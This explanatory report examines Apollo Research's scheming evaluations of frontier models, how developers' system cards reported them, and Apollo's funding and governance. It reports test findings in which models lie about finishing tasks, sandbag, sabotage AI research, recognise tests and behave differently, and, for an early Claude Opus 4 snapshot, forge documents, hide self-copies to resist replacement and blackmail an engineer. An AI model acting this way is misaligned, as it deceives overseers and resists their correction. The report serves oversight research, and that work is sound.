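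That average doesn't show that GPT-5 did worse than o3 on one test. Apollo asked the models to report measurements to an auditor when an honest report could get the organisation shut down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs with a weakly worded goal and 21% with a strongly worded one, compared with 0% and 1% for o3. In the card, OpenAI uses this test as its main illustration and gives GPT-5's two rates, but its description of the test doesn't mention that o3 was almost always honest.

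The card and Apollo's post disagree most about evaluation awareness. OpenAI wrote in the card that GPT-5 less often mentioned being tested in the runs where it acted covertly, and called this "some correlational evidence" that the model adjusts its behaviour when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo then repeated the analysis with better grading and found that the correlation came from differences between the tests.

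For example, suppose a model recognises an obvious ethics test in 40 of 100 runs and never deceives in it. In an ordinary-looking coding test, it never suspects a test and deceives in 20 of 100 runs. If we pool the 200 runs, all the deception happens in runs without awareness, which could suggest that awareness kept the model honest. But the aware and unaware runs in the ethics test have the same deception rate, zero, and the coding test has no aware runs to compare.

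In most of Apollo's environments, GPT-5's awareness had no significant relationship with deception. In one, the model was instead more likely to act covertly when it had recognised an alignment test. Apollo wrote that it no longer considered the correlation clear evidence. OpenAI added a new section on chains of thought to the card in April 2026 but left the old claim in place. The experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning is much better evidence that awareness changes behaviour, at least for that model.

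Apollo still couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere. In 48% of runs with the revised grading, GPT-5 reasoned about how the environment would score it, and in 14.4% it suspected its alignment or ethics were being tested.

In the same card, METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5 could seriously mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or copy itself and survive outside human control, and it expected the same of somewhat stronger models. OpenAI also listed assurances it had given METR, such as that it hadn't directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Apollo's passage includes no such assurances and no conclusion about stronger models. Apollo expected GPT-5's deceptive failures to be comparable to those of other frontier models, which sometimes delete tests, invent data or pretend to have finished a task.

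### Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and Muse Spark

Apollo's summaries of its work on these three models contain findings but no judgment about how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe.

Apollo reports evidence that the Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot it tested underperformed on purpose and showed "strong evaluation awareness". The summary gives no rate for either. The problem is much more serious than the summary conveys, because the evaluation awareness was high enough that Hobbhahn later said he could no longer trust the model's numbers.

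Apollo's summary for GPT-5.3-Codex reports only its near-perfect scores on sabotaging AI research, which measure ability rather than inclination. A month later, Apollo described GPT-5.4 as having low rates of sabotage, comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex's. Both summaries can be true if the second describes how often the models chose to sabotage something.

Apollo's only stated finding for Meta's Muse Spark is that the model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen by May 2026. Apollo also tested the model for six kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage and in-context scheming, but the summary gives no results for these. Putting awareness first makes sense because it determines how much readers can learn from the other results. But the summary gives no figure for it, so readers can't tell how far Muse Spark exceeded earlier models.

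### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's passage on GPT-5.5 has more precise figures than most of the earlier ones, and most of them moved in an unwelcome direction:

- The model voiced at least moderate suspicion of an alignment test in 22.1% of runs. The rates for pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%.
- On the impossible programming task, it lied about having finished in 29% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. It showed no deception on the other covert-action tasks.
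- Its average sabotage score was 0.67, while the two strongest baseline checkpoints scored 0.61 and 0.55. It beat the human baseline on every hard task that had one.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of the relevant tasks. On one of them, it answered 99.6% of questions correctly even though it had an incentive to score below 50%. But in 52% of the runs with that incentive, it voiced at least moderate suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 0% of runs without the incentive. In some runs it named the type of test. The incentive seems to have revealed the test, so Apollo can't tell whether GPT-5.5 was honest or had recognised what it was supposed to do. OpenAI included this complication in the card.

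The passage ends with Apollo's conclusion that it found no evidence of "substantially elevated risk" of catastrophic harm through scheming relative to the baseline models. The figures are consistent with this, since lying about a programming task is far less serious than catastrophic harm. But Apollo's list includes only the conclusion, so in this case the developer's document contains more bad news than Apollo's summary.

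For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI published a card with the limited preview in June 2026 and another with the public release on 9 July. In the preview card, OpenAI reported that the model's accuracy didn't drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI cautioned in the card against reading this as good news. A model that mentions tests less often may be worse at noticing them, or it may notice them without writing that down.

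The trade publication Forkast gives the rates as 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The figure in GPT-5.5's own card was 22.1%, possibly because Apollo used a different checkpoint, set of tests or definition. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is modestly lower than the older card's figure, but almost two-thirds lower than the 43% in the like-for-like comparison.

### How the verdict changed

The table below gives Apollo's conclusions in order, except those in the documents for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The entries for GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 follow OpenAI's cards, and the others follow Apollo's own list.

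| Model | Main conclusion | Judgment on catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Weak at reasoning about itself and others when acting | Unlikely to be capable of it |
| o1-preview | Has the basic abilities for simple in-context scheming | Believed not capable of it |
| o1 | Can do basic in-context scheming | Unlikely |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower scheming-related risk than o1 | None |
| o3, o4-mini | Lower scores than o1, but sandbag and sabotage when it serves their goals | None |
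| GPT-5 | Deceptive in some scenarios, comparable to other frontier models | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Sometimes falsifies data, breaks rules or denies its actions | Likely not capable of it |
| GPT-5.2 | Broadly comparable to recent models | Unlikely to be capable of it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Better than human baselines at sabotaging AI research | None |
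| GPT-5.4 | Low rates of deception, comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | Rarely deceptive, but better at sabotage | No substantially higher than the baselines |
| Muse Spark | Highest evaluation awareness so far | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of substantially higher risk than the baselines | No substantially higher than the baselines |

In 2024 Apollo judged each model's ability to cause a catastrophe in absolute terms. It last did so for GPT-5.2, in December 2025. Two months later GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed people at sabotaging AI research, and since then Apollo's conclusions about OpenAI's models have mostly been comparisons with earlier ones. Apollo hasn't explained the change in these documents, but a likely reason is that its early reassurances rested on the models being too weak to do serious damage, which gets harder to argue as they improve.

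Comparing a new model with earlier ones shows whether it adds much to the risk the public already faces, which matters for a release. The comparison is also more robust than an absolute rate because flaws in a test affect both models. When Apollo changed its scoring for GPT-5, for example, the ratio of GPT-5's rate to o3's barely moved.

But such a comparison offers little reassurance if the baseline model is itself dangerous. The baselines also change with each release. Apollo compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, whose cards were seven and eleven weeks old. It has never published a definition of "substantially". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags only increases above 25% and that each new model is 20% riskier than the one before. After five releases, the risk would be about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) its starting level, but Apollo would have flagged none of the models. Testing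 each new model against one fixed early model as well would reveal the cumulative increase.

Changes in the tests can also make it impossible to compare scores over time. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on Apollo's sabotage tasks, but in April none of the baseline checkpoints scored above 0.61. Either Apollo had made the tasks harder or the earlier scores covered only some of them, and the documents don't give enough information to relate the two results.

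Rising evaluation awareness is harder to correct for. If a new model recognises more tests than its predecessor, the two can deceive at the same rate in testing but at different rates in real use. Apollo's conclusions also concern what it did not find, and a model leaves less evidence when it recognises its tests.

In September 2026, Apollo warned against relying on its figures for GPT-6 Astra either way, and it no longer offered even a comparison as reassurance. Later that month, Apollo argued that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught problems such as the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. OpenAI attributed that attack to its own agents.

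## What happened when Apollo advised against a model or declined to assess one?

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released both models, but the released Opus 4 was a later version than the one Apollo had tested.

### The advice on Claude Opus 4

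Anthropic hired Apollo to help catch problems that Anthropic's own tests might miss. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Opus 4, largely with the methods from its December 2024 scheming paper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) includes Apollo's own summary of the results, whereas the OpenAI cards described above paraphrase Apollo.

The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Once it started scheming, it was more proactive than earlier models, and it sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. It could also underperform on purpose when it learned that a high score would stop its deployment. But it was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two older Claude Sonnet models were.

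Apollo believed the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. But in situations where deception was useful, the snapshot deceived "at such high rates" that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Internal deployment means letting the company's own staff use the model, for example to write code.

In June 2025, Apollo Research gave three main reasons for the advice:

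1. When Apollo strongly pushed the snapshot to pursue a goal, it schemed much more than any model Apollo had tested until then. Apollo had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Without that push, the snapshot still schemed at least occasionally on almost every test. Apollo thought this was clearly undesirable, even in toy settings.
3. What the snapshot did when it schemed seemed significantly more agentic and harmful than anything Apollo had seen before.

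Apollo illustrated the third reason with its most extreme transcript, from a test in which the snapshot worked for a fictional farming company and tried to protect an animal welfare strategy. The snapshot wrote a "legally binding" commitment to the strategy, with fake signatures and an invented $5 billion penalty for breaking it. It drafted a press release announcing the commitment, made hidden copies of what it treated as its own model file, and wrote a script to check for these files every five minutes and restore any that were missing. It then packaged everything for a possible transfer to the system replacing it. The plan would probably have failed even in the test, partly because the snapshot had set up the scheduler incorrectly.

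Apollo also had reasons to hesitate. It didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model, which safeguards Anthropic had applied in training or planned for release, or the model's AI Safety Level, which is Anthropic's rating of how much protection a model needs. Apollo also found it hard to predict real behaviour from its existing tests, and its improved suite wasn't ready. It decided to err on the side of caution.

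Anthropic could have supplied at least some of the missing information. Without it, Apollo could judge how the snapshot behaved but not whether the planned safeguards would make that behaviour acceptable.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot. It thought the snapshot behaved this way mainly because it obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. In Anthropic's own tests, an early snapshot told to act as a dark-web shopping assistant tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material.

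While investigating this obedience, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It didn't think the omission was the sole cause of the problem, and it needed several kinds of changes to training to correct it. Anthropic says the final model very rarely follows such instructions.

Anthropic also questioned how much Apollo's rates showed about ordinary use. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". None used a typical prompt for a helpful and honest assistant, and some had implausible details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.". This objection is reasonable against Apollo's first reason for the advice but weaker against the second, which rested on tests where Apollo gave the model a goal without urging the model to pursue it. Anthropic itself called the increase over Claude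 3.7 Sonnet "highly concerning".

Apollo hadn't run its tests on the final model, so Anthropic had no direct evidence that its changes had fixed the problem Apollo found. Anthropic relied on its own automated audits of similar scenarios and believed the final model's behaviour was "roughly in line with other deployed models".

### How the released version compared

Apollo ran the seven tasks on the released version as well, and published the comparison with Anthropic's permission.

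| Setting | Tasks with less scheming in the released version | Tasks with more | All seven tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong push towards a goal | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| Goal without a push, or no goal | 5 | 1 | Scheming roughly halved |

In the area that had worried Apollo most, the final version schemed half as often as the earlier one, but still more often than any Claude Sonnet model. On Apollo's tests, it was therefore less similar to other models than Anthropic had believed, at least compared with Anthropic's own Sonnet models.

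The pattern also fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation. If excessive obedience to system prompts caused most of the scheming, correcting it should have helped most where the prompt was most forceful, but Apollo found no significant improvement there. One possible reason is that Anthropic trained the model to resist prompts that ask for harm, and a prompt to promote renewable energy above everything else is forceful without asking for anything obviously harmful.

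The reduction probably didn't come from Anthropic training the model to pass Apollo's tests. In an October 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that Apollo hadn't shared the full details of its evaluations. Anthropic did know the general method, which Apollo had published.

Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2025) in July and September 2025. In the September version, the company still wrote that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, although Apollo had published them by then. Someone who reads only the card therefore learns of the warning but not of the partial improvement.

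### Apollo's second thoughts

In its June post, Apollo wrote that it was still uncertain whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It described the advice as a "soft recommendation" to hold back this checkpoint until Anthropic had investigated further and done more safety training. The advice in the card did not include that condition. Apollo acknowledged that people had sometimes misunderstood the advice and promised to make its recommendations more precise.

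Apollo also proposed a new wording. It kept the judgment that the snapshot couldn't cause catastrophic harm, but based the objection on ordinary deception, which was so frequent in Apollo's evaluations that everyday users would probably encounter some. Apollo then recommended that Anthropic investigate what caused the scheming, especially in cases where Apollo hadn't pushed the model toward it, and do more safety training before any deployment.

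The new wording is better advice because the developer can act on it. It also makes clear why Apollo would object to deploying a model it thought was too weak to cause a catastrophe. But the claim about everyday users is harder to support because Apollo itself has doubts about extrapolating from these tests.

Apollo reports on its list of release documents that the snapshot deceived more than any other model it had studied, but does not mention its advice. None of its later summaries on the list recommends for or against releasing a model.

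### How the press and readers reacted

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and the press reported Apollo's advice the next day. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo had "explicitly advised against deploying an early version", and noted that Anthropic, unlike some of its competitors, had published a full safety report at launch. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also said that the advice concerned an early version, and Quartz said that Apollo had tested an early snapshot.

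The blackmail in the Axios headline came from an Anthropic test in which Opus 4 learned from fictional emails that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails indicated that the replacement shared its values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. The coverage presented Apollo's findings about the early snapshot alongside Anthropic's findings about the final model, which made them easy to confuse.

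Axios also quoted Apollo's statement that the snapshot had tried to write "self-propagating worms", programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. In the most extreme transcript that Apollo later published, the model's script restores deleted files, and the model only prepares a package that might be copied elsewhere. In its post, Apollo calls the script "self-restoring", which is a better description. The card included Apollo's caveat that none of these attempts was likely to have worked.

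Readers who follow AI safety were more interested in how Anthropic responded to the advice. The LessWrong post *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* asked what a company should do when external auditors tell it not to deploy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had hired Apollo, received this feedback and then not hired it again to test the final version. The commenter thought other companies were far worse, because they neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable steps against them.

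There may have been time for a second test. Apollo generates a believable date for each scenario, and the snapshot's most extreme transcript is dated 29 April. A transcript from the released version is dated 27 May, five days after the release. If these are close to the real dates, Apollo was testing the snapshot about three weeks before the release. But Anthropic may have finished the final version only shortly before the release, and a second round could then have caused a delay.

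### Did the advice change anything?

Anthropic never publicly released the snapshot Apollo warned about, so in that sense it did what Apollo had advised. But developers routinely keep training a model after an early snapshot, and Anthropic says it had already noticed the same problems. It corrected them after Apollo's test, which may have prompted the work, made it more urgent or made no difference.

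Anthropic later wrote in its October report that information from its alignment evaluations had influenced Opus 4's training "at a high level", for example by affecting how much training the model got in avoiding harm and how strongly that training emphasised sensitivity to system prompts. Anthropic didn't separate the effect of Apollo's tests from that of its own.

In the same report, Anthropic was more specific about METR. METR's questions had revealed a misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff about whether training might discourage models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic wrote that working with METR had helped speed up some changes in its practices. Since Anthropic credited METR, the lack of similar credit for Apollo is weak evidence that Apollo's advice had less effect.

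Neither Anthropic nor Apollo has said that the launch was delayed, and Anthropic had no rule for how much the advice should count. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks, required tests for cybersecurity, autonomous capabilities and weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make such weapons. Apollo's findings were part of a separate assessment of the model's alignment, Anthropic's first, which had no threshold that could block a release.

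Apollo had also advised against using the snapshot inside the company. Anthropic used some version of Opus 4 internally before the launch. An older Claude model reviewed more than 95% of the roughly 15,000 coding sessions from the first week, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious ones. Anthropic hasn't said whether the version used internally was the snapshot Apollo tested, or whether that use began before Apollo gave its advice, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic followed this part of the advice.

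Anthropic gave METR Apollo's private report, which has some details that Apollo left out of its post, and other unpublished material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But METR was reviewing Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage was very low, not whether Apollo's advice had changed the model. To answer that second question, Anthropic would need to publish the dates when it first noticed the problem, received Apollo's findings and started its corrections.

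### No assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In the system card, it wrote that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results" and included a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed.

In preliminary testing, Apollo found no cases of egregious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. It therefore decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage" and said its testing wasn't evidence for or against the model's alignment.

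The card doesn't specify how often Apollo observed the awareness, how many tests Apollo ran, how much time it would have needed or whether it asked for more. On its own list, Apollo says only that it declined to assess the model, without giving its reasons or mentioning that it had found no egregious misalignment.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of the same model for three working days. In simulations of work inside an AI company, it found no case of the model sabotaging safety research. It also measured how well the model recognised tests.

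| UK AI Security Institute's measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation when shown one real and one simulated conversation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was better than the older models at recognising tests but mentioned them much less often, so its low rate of mentions is not reassuring. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own audits.

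Apollo and the institute seem to disagree about how often Opus 4.6 voiced its suspicions. They used different tests and may have used different snapshots, and Apollo's scenarios may have been easier to recognise. Faced with the same difficulty, the institute published its results with a warning that the model might behave differently in real use, while Apollo published no results.

Apollo hasn't explained when it considers evaluation awareness too high for an assessment. It reported findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later on Meta's Muse Spark, despite high awareness in both. The time available may have affected its decisions as much as the level of awareness. After its experience with Sonnet 4.5, Apollo may also have become more reluctant to publish results it couldn't interpret.

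### Reactions to the missing assessment

The LessWrong post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* argued that Anthropic treated Apollo's result as a non-event and buried it as a procedural footnote, when it should have been "a flashing alarm". The complaint about presentation is unfair, because Anthropic gave Apollo's statement its own section in the card and opened it by admitting that the testing was inconclusive. The post's point about consequences is stronger. Anthropic announced no extra testing or safeguards in response, and wrote only that it remained interested in working with Apollo and others on evaluation awareness.

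In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process for making release decisions was breaking down and wouldn't reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. In the LessWrong version, he predicted that future Opus models would get better at recognising tests but mention it less. If so, a tester that judges whether its results are usable by how often a model voices suspicion would become more confident as its results became less reliable.

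A few days after the launch, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed it with access to an unredacted version and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release. According to METR's summary, Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment, which drew partly on "external testing", had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent hidden goals. Given Apollo's statement, readers shouldn't count its work as part of that support. The UK institute's tests are the clearest candidate for the external testing, although the institute listed serious limitations.

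This case is easier to judge than the Opus 4 case. Anthropic released the model without a completed assessment from Apollo. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic considered waiting or changed the model because of Apollo's work. Apollo didn't identify a fault to correct, and in the published summary it didn't ask Anthropic to wait.

That summary is also a partial test of the founders' 2023 promise to admit publicly when their tools were inadequate for a dangerous model and to argue against its release. With Opus 4.6, Apollo said publicly that it couldn't reach a conclusion with the tests and time it had, but it didn't argue against the release. Apollo may not have considered this model dangerous enough for the promise to apply, but it hasn't said so.

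### What readers learn from a refusal

A finding of "no evidence" is more informative when the tester is more likely to catch a real problem. As a made-up example, suppose that 10 of every 100 models are schemers, and that testers catch nine of them and pass all 90 honest models. Of the 91 models that pass, one is a schemer, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is a schemer from 10% to about 1%.

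If the schemers instead usually recognise the tests and behave well, so that testers catch only one of them, 99 models pass and nine of those are schemers. Passing then lowers the chance that a model is a schemer only from 10% to about 9%. The system card could contain the same sentence in both cases, because developers and testers rarely estimate how many schemers their tests would miss.

By declining to assess Opus 4.6, Apollo in effect told readers that its tests would provide little evidence about that model's alignment. Readers could give the absence of egregious misalignment very little weight without treating the refusal as an accusation. Apollo gave a similar warning about GPT-6 Astra but included test figures. Those figures are useful to other researchers, but people can also quote them without the warning.

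Apollo had little reason to refuse insincerely, because a refusal may disappoint a customer and exposes the limits of Apollo's tests. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing a statement that did nothing to help sell its model. But readers can't be sure of seeing every refusal. Under terms like those OpenAI has published, an evaluator that declined to assess a model would probably need the developer's permission to say so. Without permission, the public would see a system card with no mention of Apollo, as if the developer had never asked it to test the model. Apollo lists only one refusal, for Opus 4.6, but there may have been others.

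## Who funds Apollo, and how has it grown?

Apollo started on grants, had paid contracts within a year, and took money from investors in January 2026. The grants with public amounts total about $5.3 million. Nobody has published what any contract paid, and Apollo hasn't said how much the investors put in.

### The first grants

When Apollo launched in May 2023, Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations for a project without charitable status and handles the project's legal and financial administration. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American non-profit, gave Apollo $16,000 in 2024. The Initiative's tax return, reproduced on the data site Siviq, lists the recipient as Rethink Priorities, "fiscal sponsor of Apollo Research".

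In its launch post, Apollo Research estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. It first thought it could use $4–6 million on top of its existing funding, and raised that to $7–10 million a few days later after revising its hiring plans. It expected to leave its sponsor within 6 to 12 months but didn't leave until January 2026.

In June 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended Apollo's first large grant, $1,535,480 for start-up costs, according to its *Apollo Research* (2023). Open Philanthropy mainly directed the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, lists the same grant in its *Apollo Research* (2023), so the two listings should be counted once. The grant was slightly larger than the $1.4 million gap, though Apollo may already have been counting on it when it estimated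 the gap.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gave the next largest sum, $882,500 in the second half of 2023. Of this, $490,000 came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises him and other donors on grants, $277,169 through a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants, and $115,331 through the related organisation Survival and Flourishing .Com (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

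Apollo also raised money on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. Manifund's *Apollo Research* page lists seven donations totaling $329,409, two of which made up $300,000. Apollo asked for this money to fill three positions that its bigger funders hadn't covered. It told donors that it could fund its existing team for about a year but couldn't afford to hire. Several funders had held back or given less because they expected others to cover the gap.

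Some people worried that Apollo was growing too fast. Apollo answered that it had more ideas for experiments than people to run them, and that it could pause hiring at any time, whereas a hiring round took about three months. It budgeted about $200,000 a year per person, including computing, pensions, insurance and office space. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid salaries 2 to 10 times as high as Apollo's. By Apollo's account, a software engineer at Anthropic in London earned £250,000 to £420,000 before shares.

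Apollo thought it could productively spend $5–7 million in its first year. The grants from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Manifund donors total about $2.7 million, roughly half the low end of that range.

### Later grants

Open Philanthropy's second grant to Apollo, a recommended $2,178,700 for general support, is the largest whose size is public. The announcement is undated, but Open Philanthropy had listed the grant by 2025.

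In 2025 Apollo also won a grant from the AI Safety Fund to build "black box scheming monitors", which look for signs of scheming in what an AI agent writes and does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 grantees received more than $5 million in total, an average of around $450,000 each, but doesn't give Apollo's share. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and several foundations all paid into the fund, so some of Apollo's grant probably came indirectly from companies whose models it tests.

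The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists nothing for Apollo in its 2025 round. In 2026 it recommended $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz for Apollo's work on scheming and governance.

| Date | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jun 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through three programmes | $882,500 |
| From 2023 | Donors on Manifund | $329,409 |
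| 2024 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $16,000 |
| By 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2,178,700 |
| 2025 | AI Safety Fund | Not public |
| Jan 2026 | Seed investors | Not public |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | $315,000 |

Open Philanthropy accounts for about 71% of Apollo's publicly known funding. The list of known funders is incomplete, because Apollo had seven philanthropic funders by May 2024 and hasn't named them all.

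### Contracts, and what the public figures leave out

In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) reported two commercial contracts. The UK AI Safety Institute had contracted it to build tests for deceptive abilities. Apollo had also red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning service before its release and advised an unnamed developer on the part of its safety policy on deception. Apollo didn't say which of these jobs the two contracts covered.

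By the end of 2024, Apollo had income from both governments and frontier AI companies, according to its *18-month update* (2024). It was expanding its partnerships with the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and starting new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo didn't say what the new partnerships involved or whether they were paid, and its list of release documents has no entry for Amazon or Microsoft.

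In the second half of 2024, Apollo had enough money to run for about nine months on average, above its minimum of six. Fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time, leaving less for technical work and management. Some candidates took jobs in industry because Apollo couldn't make firm offers quickly enough or meet their salary expectations. Apollo was still looking for funders who would commit at least a million dollars on a recurring basis.

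Published grants alone can't cover Apollo's costs. If each employee still cost the $200,000 a year that Apollo budgeted in 2023, its 37 staff in July 2026 would cost about $7.4 million a year, more than all the published grants since its launch combined. The difference has to come from contracts, investors and grants of unknown size. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes, so they don't know what share of Apollo's income comes from developers.

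The only public estimate of Apollo's whole budget is a guess by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in a passage that survives in Scene Wiki's *Apollo Research*. It put the budget at $15 million a year in late 2025, which would be more than $400,000 a person even with the larger team of 2026. The estimate deserves little weight because the same passage describes Apollo as testing publicly available models and leaves out its work on unreleased ones.

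### From non-profit to company

On 20 January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Unlike a charity, a PBC can sell shares to investors.

Apollo Research (2026) gave three main reasons. Demand for its research and tests was growing quickly, and it thought a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. It believed that safety research and tools were far behind what frontier AI required, and that a much larger organisation could respond better. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

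Apollo had been considering becoming a company since 2023. At its launch, it wrote that the decision would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it had a product that could make money while improving safety. It preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public funding, because it worried about the incentives of selling audits. By the time of its 2026 announcement, Apollo had a product to build, and two years of difficult fundraising had probably made becoming a company more attractive, though Apollo didn't mention a shortage of grants in the announcement.

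The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round (a company's first substantial sale of shares). Apollo also named three individual investors (Bryan Johnson, Sarah Meyohas and Srikar Varadaraj) and six organisations (Common Metal, Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund and SAIF). None of them is a developer whose models Apollo has tested. Apollo says investors offered more money than it accepted. It raised the money for its product work and had not announced another round on its blog by mid-November 2026.

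The new company also had to buy intellectual property from the non-profit. If it had taken over this donor-funded work for free, the donors' gifts would have enriched its shareholders. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the non-profit that price. The outside valuation is a sensible safeguard, but Apollo hasn't named the firm, listed what it bought or published the price, so donors who weren't told privately can't judge whether the non-profit got a fair deal.

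Apollo hadn't decided the non-profit's future when it made the announcement. Its Apollo Research AI Foundation had gained US non-profit status in late 2024, which was meant to let it leave Rethink Priorities early in 2025. Apollo now plans to spend the remaining funds in line with the non-profit's mission, for instance on building the field of evaluations or researching scheming.

Apollo still receives donations, and said it would keep using them for its governance work and some of its research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Apollo Research PBC as the recipient of a 2026 grant, so donors are now giving directly to a for-profit company.

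### The mission seats

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who have a special mandate to put its mission ahead of other considerations. Directors of an ordinary company have to look after its shareholders' interests, and directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have to balance those interests against its public purpose. The board had three seats in January 2026, so mission directors held one vote in three. They would get a second vote only when the board reached six members. Even then, the other directors could outvote them unless the mandate gives them extra powers.

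Apollo hasn't published the text of the mandate. It might let a mission director block a sale of the company or a change of purpose, or only protect the director from being sued for voting against the shareholders' interests. Apollo says it is still working on other governance mechanisms.

The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Apollo says mission directors are independent of the company and its funders, but Kokotajlo had already been one of Apollo's three official advisers since at least April 2024. His group also shares a donor with Apollo. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,305,000 from Tallinn for the AI Futures Project, compared with Tallinn's $9,000 for Apollo. Tallinn isn't among the investors Apollo named, so this connection is weak.

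In July 2026, Apollo Research's team page listed only Kokotajlo on its board of directors. Apollo's January announcement didn't name the other board members either.

### Staff and offices

Apollo began with eight people, one of whom was due to join a few months later, and Millidge left early on. It then grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, by May 2024. This was the bottom of the range it had predicted on Manifund, which was 15 to 30 people by that June if it got the funding it sought. It hired five more people in the second half of 2024.

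A mid-2026 Apollo Research job advert described a team of about 35 in London and elsewhere in Europe. The July 2026 team page lists 37 staff, not counting directors and advisers. Of these, 27 are technical, four work on governance and policy, and the other six are Hobbhahn and people in operations and finance. The job titles don't show how many of the technical staff test models and how many build the product.

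Three of the original eight were still on the page: Hobbhahn, the chief operating officer Chris Akin and the researcher Jérémy Scheurer. Lee Sharkey's departure is probably the most significant. In December 2024 he was chief strategy officer and led the interpretability team, which was developing a way to split a neural network into simple parts that each do a recognisable job. Apollo wanted to become a leading interpretability group outside the big developers and was looking for a large funder to support it.

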